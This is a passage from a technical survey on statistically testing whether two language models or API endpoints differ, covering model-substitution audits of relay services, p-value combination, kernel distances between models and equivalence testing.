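Fresh answers to the old prompts are weaker confirmation than answers to new prompts. If A refuses one oddly worded question about aspirin and B does not, new answers to that question will confirm the difference, but they are no evidence that A refuses medical questions in general. Testing that claim requires new medical questions, selected by looking only at the prompts, because selecting them by the answers would reintroduce the original bias.

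To test a hypothesis stated in words, a blinded judge can compare the two models' answers to each new prompt and pick the one that shows the behaviour more. If the models do not differ, the judge is equally likely to pick either model when it picks one. If each pick has a 90% chance of matching the hypothesis, eight picks give 81% power at the 0.05 level. If the chance is 60%, the tester needs about 155 picks for similar power. When the behaviour appears on only 3.4% of prompts, the tester needs about 235 prompts to get eight picks, unless the hypothesis also states which prompts to use.

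PromptSplit can have the same kind of confirmation. The tester computes an eigenvector v from half of the prompts. For each prompt in the other half, with answers a from A and b from B, the tester calculates

(v · f(x, a))² − (v · f(x, b))²

The average over new prompts estimates vᵀΛv. If the models do not differ, its expected value is zero, and randomly swapping a and b gives the correct threshold. For the opposite models, with v pointing to refused medical prompts, the average is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. An eigenvector that only reflects noise gives a value near zero.

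Pope and colleagues use different prompts for discovery and validation. Kempf and colleagues hold out 500 prompts. Google DeepMind's agent proposes and checks its hypotheses in one continuous investigation, and decides when it has enough evidence. The team expects that using separate agents to propose and check hypotheses would substantially reduce false positives.

The within-prompt shuffle is not valid for an agent's complete log, because the agent chose later prompts after seeing earlier answers and might have chosen different prompts if the labels on those answers had been swapped. The bets described earlier remain valid however the agent chooses its prompts, as long as a fair coin flip determines which model answers each one. Testing a hypothesis about a class of prompts still requires prompts that the agent did not choose.

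### Which prompts a finding applies to

Adaptive search also changes the prompt distribution, because an agent that finds something unusual writes more prompts like the one that revealed it. Suppose two models differ only on prompts with a certain phrase, which occurs in one of every 1,000 user prompts. An agent that has discovered the phrase may include it in half of its prompts. The models would then differ on half of the prompts in the agent's log, but on only 0.1% of users' prompts. Both figures are averages of the same conditional difference over different prompt distributions.

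An agent's log can therefore show that a difference exists but not how often it occurs in use. To estimate the frequency, the tester can draw a random sample of real prompts, count how many meet the hypothesis's condition, and send those to both models. The Fibonacci finding could be correct and still affect almost nobody, but a difference in refusals of questions about overdoses might matter even if it were equally rare.

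A negative result also depends on the prompts. Pope and colleagues' pipeline would have reported no difference in the model trained to forget Harry Potter if Persona had been its only source of prompts. It is harder to say what a negative result covers when an agent chooses the prompts, because its choices depend on its seeds, its instructions and the answers it receives. The tester should keep the complete list of prompts so that others can see which topics the search missed.

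*Model-diff* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes its inputs from the models themselves. It samples token sequences whose average log-probability under one model lies in a chosen range, and weights the sample so that every sequence in that range counts equally. It then compares the log-probabilities that the two models assign to each sequence, and repeats the process with sequences sampled from the second model. The results apply to a well-defined set of texts, and nobody has to select them by topic. But the sample does not reflect how often users write such texts, and the method requires log-probabilities for whole sequences, which many commercial services do not provide.

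## Auditing a served model for rare or partial changes

An update may make a model refuse every question about one drug while all its other answers stay the same. A provider may instead send one in a hundred requests, chosen at random, to a cheaper model. If about 1% of requests concern that drug, both changes affect about 1% of answers, but they need different tests.

### Few prompts or few requests

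In the first case, let the difference between the two models' average answer features be the same vector δ on a share ρ of the prompts and zero on the rest. Pooling averages this difference over the prompts before squaring it, while the ECMMD squares it first:

pooled MMD² = ‖ρδ‖² = ρ²‖δ‖²

ECMMD = ρ‖δ‖²

If the change affects 1% of prompts, the ECMMD is 100 times as large as the pooled squared MMD.

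In the second case, the provider sends each request to the cheaper model with probability ε. If R(y|x) is that model's conditional output distribution, the served distribution is

P_B(y|x) = (1 − ε) P_A(y|x) + ε R(y|x)

Average features mix in the same proportions, so

μ_B(x) − μ_A(x) = ε(μ_R(x) − μ_A(x))

MMD²(x) = ε² ‖μ_R(x) − μ_A(x)‖²

When the provider picks requests for the cheaper model at random, the squared MMD falls as ε² on every prompt, and so does the ECMMD. Conditioning on the prompt still keeps opposite differences from cancelling, but every prompt's outputs mix the two models. The earlier scaling applies when the provider chooses by prompt, for example by sending all coding questions to the cheaper model.

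### A change on 1% of prompts

Suppose A refuses 5% of prompts. B behaves the same way except on a particular 1% of prompts, which A always answers and B always refuses, so B's overall refusal rate is 6%. A tester who compares the overall rates, with a new prompt for every answer, needs this many answers from each model for 80% power at the 0.05 level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.01² ≈ 8,150

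Now suppose the tester sends each of 200 random prompts to each model ten times, for 2,000 answers per model. The sample includes at least one affected prompt with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. On such a prompt, A refuses none of the ten times and B refuses all ten. Of the 184,756 ways to label ten of the twenty answers as A's, only two are this extreme, so Fisher's exact test, a permutation test for counts, gives a p-value of 0.000011. To account for testing 200 prompts, the Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest p-value by 200, which gives 0.002. The power is therefore about 87%, whereas comparing overall rates with the same number of answers would have a power of only 28%.

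Eight answers per prompt are enough here, because the smallest possible p-value is then 0.00016. The same 2,000 answers would cover 250 prompts and raise the chance of including an affected one to 92%. With seven answers per prompt, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0006, which fails the correction when there are more than 85 prompts. The test would be harder if B refused the affected prompts only half of the time. A typical result would then be five refusals against none, with a p-value of 0.03, and the tester would need about 30 answers per prompt.

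Testing in two stages takes fewer queries. The tester first sends 1,000 prompts twice to each model and keeps those that A answered both times and B refused both times. These will be the ten or so affected prompts and perhaps a few others. The tester then collects ten new responses from each model to each of these prompts to show which prompts the models treat differently. The correction for multiple testing covers only the prompts in the second stage.

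### Combining the evidence from many prompts

The Bonferroni correction uses only the smallest p-value. That suits a large difference on one prompt, but it wastes the evidence if the models differ slightly on all of them. Fisher's combination method, which is separate from his exact test, adds up the logarithms of all J p-values:

F = −2 Σ_j log p_j

If the models do not differ and the p-values are independent, F follows a chi-squared distribution with 2J degrees of freedom.

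Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use the Cauchy combination test:

T = (1/J) Σ_j tan(π(½ − p_j))

p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

A p-value of 0.5 contributes zero to the sum, and a very small p-value p_j contributes about 1/(πp_j). When one tiny p-value dominates, the combined p-value is close to J times that p-value, as with Bonferroni. When several are small, the combined p-value is lower than Bonferroni's. The table compares the methods for 20 prompts.

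| p-values on the 20 prompts | Bonferroni | Fisher | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 0.0005, nineteen of 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Twenty of 0.1 | 1 | 0.000005 | 0.10 |

Fisher's method is the best choice for small differences spread over many prompts, while Bonferroni and the Cauchy method suit a difference concentrated on a few. Fisher's method also assumes that the p-values are independent, which fails if, for example, one overloaded server handled many of the requests. Bonferroni is valid under any dependence, and the Cauchy approximation tolerates dependence when the combined p-value is small.

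With few answers per prompt, many p-values equal exactly 1. Fisher's method then loses power, and the Cauchy method fails because a single p-value of 1 contributes minus infinity to the sum, however small the other p-values are. Miao and colleagues' algorithm assigns a p-value of 1 to any question that both endpoints always answer identically. It raises p-values below 0.0001 to 0.0001 but sets no upper limit. A tester who uses the Cauchy method should therefore cap p-values a little below 1. Alternatively, the tester can use the combined value as the statistic in a within-prompt shuffle, which gives the correct threshold for any of the three methods.

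### Tests for a replaced model

Miao and colleagues designed their test for relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. The test has five questions, two in Chinese and three in English, each answered by choosing from a short list of options such as letters, numbers or colours. The tester collects 1,000 answers to each question once from the official endpoint and 50 to each from the relay, or 250 in all. For each question, the tester compares the two sets of counts using Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which sums (observed − expected)²/expected over the options. The expected counts assume that both endpoints choose any given option at the same rate.

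Miao and colleagues compared each of 16 models with itself and with the other 15, running 1,000 audits per pair. The average combined p-value was about 0.5 to 0.6 when a model was compared with itself and below 0.005 for every substitution. For four of the models, they plot the share of correct decisions, which was above 99.5%. This share averages over 15 substitutes and one honest endpoint, so a test that caught every substitution but wrongly flagged the honest endpoint in 8% of audits would still score 99.5%. An audit of these four models costs $0.003 to $0.048, plus a one-time $0.06 to $0.96 for the reference answers.

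A model's mistakes can also help identify it. *KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) uses questions at the edge of what the claimed model knows, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. It keeps a question if the claimed model gives the same answer under several settings, even if that answer is wrong. Other models also know the common facts, and the claimed model answers inconsistently about very obscure ones. For facts in between, the claimed model can give a consistent answer that other models often don't give.

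The test allows for the claimed model's own inconsistency. For example, when Fang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 its 317 questions again, its answers differed from the stored ones on five, or 1.6%. The upper 99% confidence limit for that rate is about 4.1%. The test reports a difference if, at a true rate of 4.1%, the probability of at least as many mismatches as the audited endpoint produced is below 0.05. For GPT-5.4, the threshold is 20 mismatches. Each question needs only one answer from the endpoint, and ten questions fit into one request. Every mismatch counts against the endpoint, so differences on different questions cannot cancel out.

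In an audit of 16 commercial endpoints, the test detected all 155 substitutions by a model in the same price class or a cheaper one. It flagged none of the 16 honest endpoints, and none of 28 in a later round. With no false alarms among 44 endpoints, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6.6%, at 95% confidence. The test missed 13 of the 85 substitutions by a model from a more expensive class, ten of them with GPT-4.1-nano as the claimed model. A stronger model gets many of a weaker one's borderline facts right, so it often agrees with the stored answers. A provider has little reason to substitute a more expensive model, but these misses show that an endpoint can pass even if its output distribution differs on the audited questions. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

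Fang and colleagues then audited 28 endpoints at six relay platforms and flagged seven, six of which were advertised as Claude models. If every endpoint had served the advertised model, testing at the 0.05 level would have produced at most 1.4 flags on average. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 in a cheap and an expensive version. The cheap version failed the test on five platforms, and the expensive version failed on one. This pattern is consistent with platforms substituting a different model, but nobody outside the platforms knows what they served.

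Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, compare models by which tools they call. Many services run models as agents that can use external programs, and some return only the tool call, without any text. Each of 20 prompt templates offers several tools that do the same job, such as different calendar services, in random order. Wang and colleagues send each template 50 times, for a total of 1,000 requests per endpoint, and estimate that this costs well under a dollar. They test for differences in the chosen tools using the one-hot MMD and a within-prompt shuffle, treating each template as a prompt. The test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open models and never rejected when it compared a model with itself. With ten templates and 500 requests, it missed one pair.

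These tests can use few prompts because replacing a model changes its answers almost everywhere. They would almost certainly miss a model that refuses a particular 1% of prompts. Five questions about letters and colours, or 20 about calendars and email, cannot detect a change confined to drug doses.

### When only some requests go to another model

If a provider sends a randomly chosen share ε of requests to a different model, the squared MMD is proportional to ε². Data from Wang and colleagues, who replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini on varying shares of requests, are consistent with this. Their statistic includes sampling noise, which can be estimated from its value when all requests go to GPT-4o. After subtracting this value, the statistic is 0.63 times its full-substitution value when the share is 80% and 0.36 times when it is 60%, compared with the expected 0.64 and 0.36. Their test detected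 the substitution at 60% but not at 50%, so a provider could send half of a customer's requests to the cheaper model without detection.

A smaller squared MMD does not always require proportionately more answers, because the amount of noise matters too. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, exploit this in a method called IRIS. They ask models for random digits or coin flips and train a classifier to estimate which model produced a given string. A string counts as a "tell" if the classifier considers it sufficiently unlikely to come from the claimed model. If the claimed model produces tells at a rate α and the substitute at a rate q, the rate at the audited endpoint is

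(1 − ε)α + εq

If α is practically zero, a single tell is enough to reject, and the chance of seeing none in m answers is (1 − εq)^m. To keep this chance below 5%, the tester needs about log(20)/(εq) answers, a number that grows as 1/ε. If the claimed model also produces tells regularly, the tester has to detect a small increase in their rate against random variation, and the number grows as 1/ε². The table shows how many answers are needed for 95% power at the 0.05 level if half of the substitute's answers are tells.

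| Share of requests substituted | Claimed model almost never produces a tell | Claimed model produces a tell 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | about 2,000 |
| 1% | 600 | about 194,000 |

In the last row, α counts as practically zero only if it is below about one in 12,000, and verifying that takes a great many reference answers.

Zhang and colleagues found a pattern close to the favourable one among 17 models offered through OpenRouter. Separating honest from diluted service well typically took 64 answers when 5% of requests went to the substitute, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%. These figures are based on how well the scores rank the two kinds of service. For actual audits, the researchers use a test that fixes the claimed model's tell rate in advance and looks for an increase over it. This makes the false alarm rate more dependable, but the number of answers needed grows as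 1/ε². With 80 requests, 30% of them sent to the substitute, the test had an average power of 85% and a false alarm rate of 1.7%.

That power applies to 218 of the 272 ordered pairs of models. Zhang and colleagues excluded the other 54 because the two models' answers overlapped too much, often because they came from the same family. But a provider looking for a cheap substitute might well choose a smaller model from the same family. The false alarm rate may also be higher in other settings. When Fang and colleagues ran IRIS on their own 16 honest endpoints, it flagged four of them.

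Fang and colleagues simulated partial substitution for eight pairs of models, using two rounds of questions. Their test reached 95% power when between 15% and 34% of requests went to a budget model, or between 22% and 55% to a model of the same class. They replayed stored answers and assumed that the provider routes each request independently. All these audits can fail if a provider recognises the test prompts and sends them to the genuine model.

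### Harmless changes

A test of strict equality can correctly reject because the temperature, system prompt, numerical precision or serving software changed, but the customer may only want to know whether the provider swapped the model.

Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They tested five open models with three different system prompts added, leaving the weights and decoding settings unchanged. The prompts were a single space, a short sentence and a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens. Model Equality Testing rejected in 10 of the 15 cases and the rank-based uniformity test in 8. With only the single space added, Model Equality Testing rejected for three of the five models. The tool-choice test rejected once, for a small Gemma model that changed the format of its tool calls under the longest prompt. Hidden additions like these seem to be common. In a scan of 75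 endpoints on OpenRouter, 44% reported a number of prompt tokens that did not match the model's official template.

Even when an audit uses short multiple-choice answers, a genuine model can fail because its configuration has changed. Miao and colleagues tested 26 configuration changes on up to four genuine models. With minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits, but some of the other models often failed. After moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lower case, DeepSeek's Flash model failed at least 99% of audits. Serving software and precision also affect the results. Zhang and colleagues' test could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open model.

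An auditor can measure something that harmless changes barely affect, such as tool choice or the answers to Fang and colleagues' factual questions. Across six combinations of role prompt, temperature and retrieved documents, their test detected all 60 substitutions and flagged none of the 30 set-ups that served the claimed model. But a test this robust also misses changes that some customers care about, such as a new system prompt that alters the tone of every answer.

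### A null hypothesis with many members

The tester can also widen the null hypothesis. Let C be a list of configurations that count as honest, and let P_A,c be the output distributions of the claimed model under configuration c. The composite null hypothesis is

P_B(y|x) = P_A,c(y|x) for some c in C, every output y and almost every prompt x.

The tester computes a p-value for each accepted configuration and flags the provider only if the largest is at or below 0.05. If the provider is honest, one of the configurations is the true one, and its p-value is that low at most 5% of the time. The largest p-value is at least as high, so the false alarm rate is also at most 5%. Gao and colleagues used a list of two configurations when they accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights. A longer list lowers power, since the test cannot detect a substitute that resembles any accepted configuration. The guarantee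 also covers only the configurations on the list. If an honest provider's servers run two different set-ups, their combined output is a mixture that may not be on the list.

*API-TAIL* applies this idea to partial substitution. The method needs the claimed model's weights and one answer to each of 200 prompts. A local copy of the model computes the surprisal s_t of every token in an answer, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. It also computes the mean H_t and variance v_t that the surprisal would have if the model had chosen the token itself. The answer's score is

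z = Σ_t (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ_t v_t)

Suppose that at each of 30 positions the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. An answer from the model contains three of the unlikely tokens on average, and z exceeds 3 for an answer with eight or more.

A higher temperature makes all of a provider's answers more surprising, while partial substitution adds a few very surprising ones. The method therefore first fits the temperature so that the scores of all 200 answers sum to about zero, which removes most of the common shift. In one setting, the fitted temperature moved only from 0.50 to 0.57 when a tenth of the answers came from a substitute, so those answers still stood out. The method then counts the answers with z above 3. The threshold is the largest 95th percentile of this count across the honest configurations, and it ranged from five to eight answers out of 200 in the four main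 settings.

*API-TAIL* tested this on 26 endpoints that appeared to serve Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it as claimed. No endpoint failed more than 6.9% of audits. To measure power, it mixed answers from real substitutes into answers from a local copy of the claimed model. The table gives the power when 10% of requests went to the substitute. Short answers had at most 30 tokens, and long ones had at most 400 and used the provider's default settings.

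| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
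| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. For long answers on the developer's own platform, the test's power was only 7%, even with 400 requests and the substitute answering 25% of them. The test counts only answers that are unusually improbable under the claimed model, so it can't detect a substitute whose answers have ordinary probabilities under that model. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

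When thresholds were set from the same list of honest configurations, Model Equality Testing and the rank-based uniformity test had no power against the main substitutes at a 10% share, and neither exceeded a false alarm rate of 0.5%. Fang and colleagues had found the opposite problem in their experiment with role prompts and temperatures, where Model Equality Testing detected every substitution but also flagged 29 of 30 honest set-ups. The experiments used different models and settings, but their different null hypotheses probably explain much of the contrast. A threshold set from one reference configuration raises alarms over harmless changes, while one that covers all the honest configurations can be too high to detect substitutions if the statistic doesn't separate them from harmless changes.

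The results depend on which configurations the list treats as acceptable. When the list left out those that penalise repeated words, the Qwen developer's own endpoint failed 27% of audits with short answers. The list included 4-bit weights, and three Qwen endpoints serving them almost never failed, although a customer who paid for full precision might have wanted to know about the lower precision. Five Gemma endpoints with 4-bit weights passed nearly every audit with short answers but failed between 2% and 53% of those with long ones. One Qwen provider discloses that it adds its own system prompt, and its endpoint failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A tester who considers that prompt legitimate would have to add it to the list and recalculate the threshold.

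## Measuring how large the difference is

A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data, so it does not measure size. If model A refuses 5.0% of a million requests and model B refuses 5.1% of another million, the p-value is about 0.001. If A refuses five requests out of ten and B refuses eight out of ten, the p-value is 0.35, although the observed gap is 300 times as large.

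With enough answers, a test that is sensitive to a difference will detect it, however small. When Gao and colleagues compared texts character by character, they detected the 8-bit copy of Llama-3 8B in 30% of runs with ten answers per prompt and in 96% with 50, although the copy was equally far from the original in both cases. To measure the difference, a tester has to estimate that distance and give a margin of error.

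### Subtracting within-prompt randomness

A simple method is to send each prompt once to both models, score how different the two answers are, and average the scores over prompts. This average includes each model's own randomness, because two answers from the same model usually differ too. Suppose the score d is 1 if exactly one of the two answers is a refusal and 0 otherwise. For the two models that refuse opposite topics, two answers from A to the same prompt disagree 18% of the time, and an answer from A disagrees with one from B 82% of the time.

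Ranking pairs of models by how often their outputs disagree can put the pairs in the wrong order. Two copies of a model that refuses each prompt with probability 50% disagree on 50% of prompts. Two models that refuse each prompt with probabilities 5% and 15% disagree on only 18.5%, even though their behavior differs.

To remove the randomness, the tester doubles the distance between the models and subtracts each model's distance from itself:

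corrected distance = 2E[d(a, b)] − E[d(a, a′)] − E[d(b, b′)]

For the opposite models this is 2 × 0.82 − 0.18 − 0.18 = 1.28, for the two copies it is 0, and for the models that refuse 5% and 15% of the time it is 0.02. These values are the per-prompt squared MMDs with a one-hot kernel on refusals, because that kernel equals 1 − d. With a yes-or-no outcome, the squared MMD is twice the squared gap in rates, so 1.28 corresponds to a gap of 80 percentage points and 0.02 to a gap of 10. If d is the Euclidean distance between two answers' embedding vectors, the formula gives the energy distance, which is zero only if the two models' vectors have the same distribution.

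The tester needs at least two answers from each model to each prompt to measure how much the model's own answers vary. Collecting more answers doesn't remove the need to subtract this variation. Oyama and colleagues also calculated an embedding distance from ten answers per prompt, defined as one minus the average cosine similarity between the two models' answers, where a similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. For two copies of a model whose answers vary, the expected distance is the same positive number with ten answers as with a thousand.

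### A map of 32 models

Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, compared 32 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Each model answered the same 10,000 prompts once. An embedding model turned every answer into a vector e of 4,096 numbers, and the distance between two models is the average distance between their vectors for the same prompt:

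D_mean = (1/N) Σ_i ‖e_A(x_i) − e_B(x_i)‖

Differences in opposite directions on different prompts cannot cancel out in this average. For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest other model belonged to the same family, whereas about five would be expected if neighbours were random. The closest pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, were 6.8 apart. GPT-2, from 2019, was 88.5 away from the other models on average.

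Qiao and colleagues do not subtract within-prompt randomness, which they list among the study's limitations. They point out that D_mean estimates the average distance between independently drawn answers, which can differ from the distance between the models' average vectors unless a model's answers to the same prompt hardly vary. The corrected distance cannot be negative, so the self-distances of the two closest models should average no more than about 6.8. The limit for GPT-2 is much higher, and its own randomness may account for some of its large distance from the other models.

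The missing correction also affects the study's main finding about time. Newer models were closer on average to models from other families, with a correlation of −0.52 between distance and release date. Different companies' models may have become more alike, but newer models may also give more consistent answers to a repeated prompt, which would reduce D_mean without any convergence. Sending even 1,000 of the prompts a second time would help separate these explanations. GPT-2 may also account for much of the correlation, because it is both the most distant model and the oldest by nearly four years.

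As a check, Qiao and colleagues represented each answer as a set of token vectors and calculated the squared MMD between the two answers' sets. This ranked the 496 pairs of models almost the same way as D_mean, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. But this MMD compares the tokens in two individual answers, so it is also positive for two different answers from one model. The agreement therefore does not show that within-prompt randomness is small.

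### Ignoring which answer belongs to which prompt

Qiao and colleagues also used a Gromov–Wasserstein (GW) distance, which does not pair answers by prompt. For each model, they made a table C of how dissimilar its answers to different prompts are from one another. The method then matches A's answers to B's in the way that makes the two tables most alike:

GW = min_π Σ_{i,j,k,l} (C_A[i, j] − C_B[k, l])² π_ik π_jl

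Here π_ik is the weight of the match between A's answer i and B's answer k. Suppose A answers "yes" to half of the prompts and "no" to the rest, and B gives the opposite answer to every prompt. Matching A's "yes" answers to B's "yes" answers, and "no" to "no", makes the two tables identical, so the GW distance is zero even though the models disagree on every prompt.

With this distance, only 14 of the 32 models had a nearest neighbour from the same family, compared with 21 for D_mean. The drop suggests that the pairing of prompts and answers contains information about a model's origin, but two other changes may have contributed. The GW comparison used 256 prompts instead of 10,000 because it takes more computation, and it keeps only the relations among the answer vectors, not their positions. Recalculating D_mean on the same 256 prompts would show how much of the drop came from the smaller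 sample.

### Conditional log-likelihood vectors

Oyama and colleagues avoid sampling noise by using responses that they chose in advance. They took 10,000 pairs of prompts and responses from Tulu 3, a public collection of training data for chatbots. For each of 552 models, they calculated the log-probability of every response given its prompt:

ℓ_A = (log P_A(y_1|x_1), …, log P_A(y_N|x_N))

This list of 10,000 numbers is the model's conditional log-likelihood vector. Subtracting the list's own average from every entry gives a centred vector ξ_A, and

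KL ≈ ‖ξ_A − ξ_B‖² / (2N)

where KL is the conditional KL divergence averaged over prompts. Two copies of the same model have a distance of zero, apart from rounding errors, so there is nothing to subtract.

To see why the formula works, let r = log P_A(y|x) − log P_B(y|x) and suppose that r is small. Multiplying B's probabilities by e^r gives A's, which add up to 1, so E_B[e^r] = 1. Replacing e^r with 1 + r + r²/2 then gives E_B[r] ≈ −½E_B[r²]. The KL divergence is the average of r over A's answers:

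KL = E_A[r] = E_B[r e^r] ≈ E_B[r] + E_B[r²] ≈ ½E_B[r²]

Since the average of r is only about as large as r², the square of that average is negligible, and E_B[r²] nearly equals the variance of r. The squared distance between the centred vectors, divided by N, estimates this variance. The fixed responses don't come from B, but this makes little difference if both models are close to the source of those responses.

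For example, suppose A refuses 50% of the time, B 60%, and the source of the responses 55%. The KL divergence and the approximation are then both 0.029 bits. For the two models that refuse opposite topics, the KL divergence is 2.54 bits. The approximation gives 3.48 bits if the source refuses half of the prompts on each topic, and 1.25 bits if the source is model A.

Oyama and colleagues compared the approximation with a direct estimate, for which each model wrote answers and both models in a pair scored them. The rank correlation between the two was 0.94 for eight models and 0.83 for 24 more varied ones. Among the 24, it was 0.91 for pairs from the same family and 0.78 for pairs from different families, as expected, since the approximation assumes similar models. These checks used the compared models' own answers as the fixed responses, which is probably a more favourable case than the map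 of 552 models, which uses the same Tulu 3 responses for all of them.

For the map, they also raised the lowest 2% of log-probabilities to a common minimum. This keeps a few extreme values from dominating the distances, but it also shrinks the measured difference when one model almost never gives a response that the other gives often.

The method requires the probability of a text that the model did not generate. An API that returns only text does not provide this probability, and one that lists only the few most likely tokens will often omit some tokens of a fixed response. Oyama and colleagues therefore used only models with public weights, a restriction that excludes the Claude and Gemini models in the 32-model study.

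### Distances among 13 models in 2024

The MMD includes the subtraction and needs only text. In 2024, Gao and colleagues used it to estimate the distances between eight open models and five from OpenAI, including distances within each group. They collected an average of 100 answers from every model to each of 25 Wikipedia prompts and compared the answers using the Hamming kernel. Models from the same family were mostly close together regardless of size, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and a preview version of GPT-4 were not.

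The researchers used these distances as a scale for their audit of commercial endpoints. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo were each 0.03 away from the original Llama-3 8B weights, while Phi-3 mini and OLMo 7B, two small models from other developers, were 0.04 away. Perplexity's endpoint thus differed from the model it was meant to serve about as much as a different model would, which a p-value could not have shown.

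### Prompts, features and settings

All these distances are averages over prompts, so they depend on how often each kind of prompt occurs. Suppose the squared MMD between two models is 1.28 on medical prompts and 0 on legal prompts. The ECMMD is then 1.15 for a hospital whose prompts are 90% medical and 0.13 for a law firm whose prompts are 10% medical. Qiao and colleagues drew 10,000 prompts from 13 public benchmarks, but only 421 came from the two coding benchmarks. A company whose customers mainly write code would need to give coding prompts more weight than this 4% share.

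The measured difference depends just as much on which features of the output are compared. Suppose A recommends 400 mg of a drug and B recommends 900 mg in an otherwise identical sentence. A one-hot kernel treats the two answers as completely different, the Hamming kernel treats them as nearly the same, and a kernel that checks only for refusals treats them as identical. Their embeddings may also be close together.

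Qiao and colleagues repeated their analysis with three other embedding models. The new distances had rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 with the original ones, and between 19 and 22 models had a nearest neighbour from the same family. The order of the distances was therefore fairly stable, but each embedding model has its own scale, so a distance of 6.8 is hard to interpret by itself. A tester can compare it with the distance produced by a familiar change on the same scale, such as the distance between a model and its 4-bit copy.

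The distance between two models' outputs can also be a poor predictor of how much the models differ in quality. On coding tasks, Gao and colleagues found that the MMD between two versions of a model explained about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. Some pairs had a large MMD even though both versions solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, because code can fail in many different ways.

Decoding settings can change the distance between two models even when their weights stay the same. Suppose A gives the tokens "seven" and "three" scores of 2 and 1, and B gives them scores of 1 and 2. The squared MMD with a one-hot kernel is 0.12 at temperature 2, 0.43 at temperature 1, 1.16 at temperature 0.5, and 2, its maximum, with greedy decoding. In practice, when Gao and colleagues compared three models at temperature 1 with the same models at 0.5 and 1.5, their test detected the change in at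 least 97% of runs.

The wording around a prompt has a similar effect. Oyama and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to every prompt, repeated every prompt twice, or did both. Each edit shifted the models' log-likelihood vectors systematically, and the shift from both edits was close to the sum of the two separate shifts, with a median relative error of about 6%. The distance between two models can therefore include a difference between their prompt templates.

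### Confidence intervals

The tester can find the margin of error by resampling prompts. The tester takes the corrected distances for n prompts, draws n of them at random with replacement, and averages the draws. After a few thousand repetitions, the range spanned by the middle 90% of the averages is a 90% confidence interval. Each prompt keeps all its answers, because treating repeated answers to one prompt as independent would make the interval too narrow. Gao and colleagues resampled answers to the same 25 Wikipedia prompts when they estimated how far endpoints were from the original weights, so the spread of their estimates does not measure how much the distances would change with other prompts.

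The bootstrap interval is unreliable when the models differ only on rare prompts. If they differ on 1% of prompts, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none of those prompts. Every resample then also contains none, so the interval stays close to zero. The tester can then say only, with 95% confidence, that the models differ on at most 1.5% of prompts.

Resampling prompts captures only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. The trend over time also depends on which 32 models were compared, and models from the same family are not independent of one another. More prompts would make each distance more precise, but the trend would still be based on the same 32 models.

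### From equality to practical equivalence

To show that two models are similar enough, a tester must first choose τ, the largest acceptable ECMMD, before collecting the data. The null hypothesis is now that the ECMMD is at least τ. If the upper end of the 90% interval is below τ, the tester rejects this hypothesis at the 0.05 level and concludes that the models are equivalent in practice. The table shows four possible results for refusals with τ = 0.02, which corresponds to a gap in refusal rates of 10 percentage points on every prompt. The intervals can include negative values because the estimate can be negative by chance.

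| 90% interval for the ECMMD | Test of equality | Test of equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| −0.002 to 0.004 | No difference detected | Equivalent |
| 0.001 to 0.006 | Difference detected | Equivalent |
| −0.010 to 0.050 | No difference detected | Equivalence not shown |
| 0.030 to 0.060 | Difference detected | Equivalence not shown |

In the third row, the tester has too little data. An equality test would let a provider pass, while an equivalence test would require more evidence.

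The amount of data needed depends on how much each model's answers to the same prompt vary. If two identical models refuse every prompt 5% of the time and the tester collects two answers per prompt from each, showing equivalence with 80% power takes roughly 420 prompts. If both refuse half of the time, it takes about 11,600. When the models are identical, collecting four answers per prompt on half as many prompts reduces the variance of the estimate by about 61%, but the smaller set of prompts is less likely to include a rare difference. For log-likelihood vectors, however, Oyama and colleagues show that one response per prompt gives the smallest variance for a fixed total number of responses.

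One way to choose the tolerance τ is to measure the distance between two configurations that the tester already accepts. But a limit on the average can permit a severe change on a few prompts. An ECMMD of 0.02 can mean a 10-percentage-point gap in refusal rate on every prompt, or a switch from never refusing to always refusing on 1% of prompts. If the second case is unacceptable, the tester needs separate tolerances for the relevant groups of prompts.

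### Distance and safety

A large distance can be harmless. If one model always puts its advice in a table and the other never does, the total variation distance is at its maximum of 1 on every prompt, even if the advice is the same.

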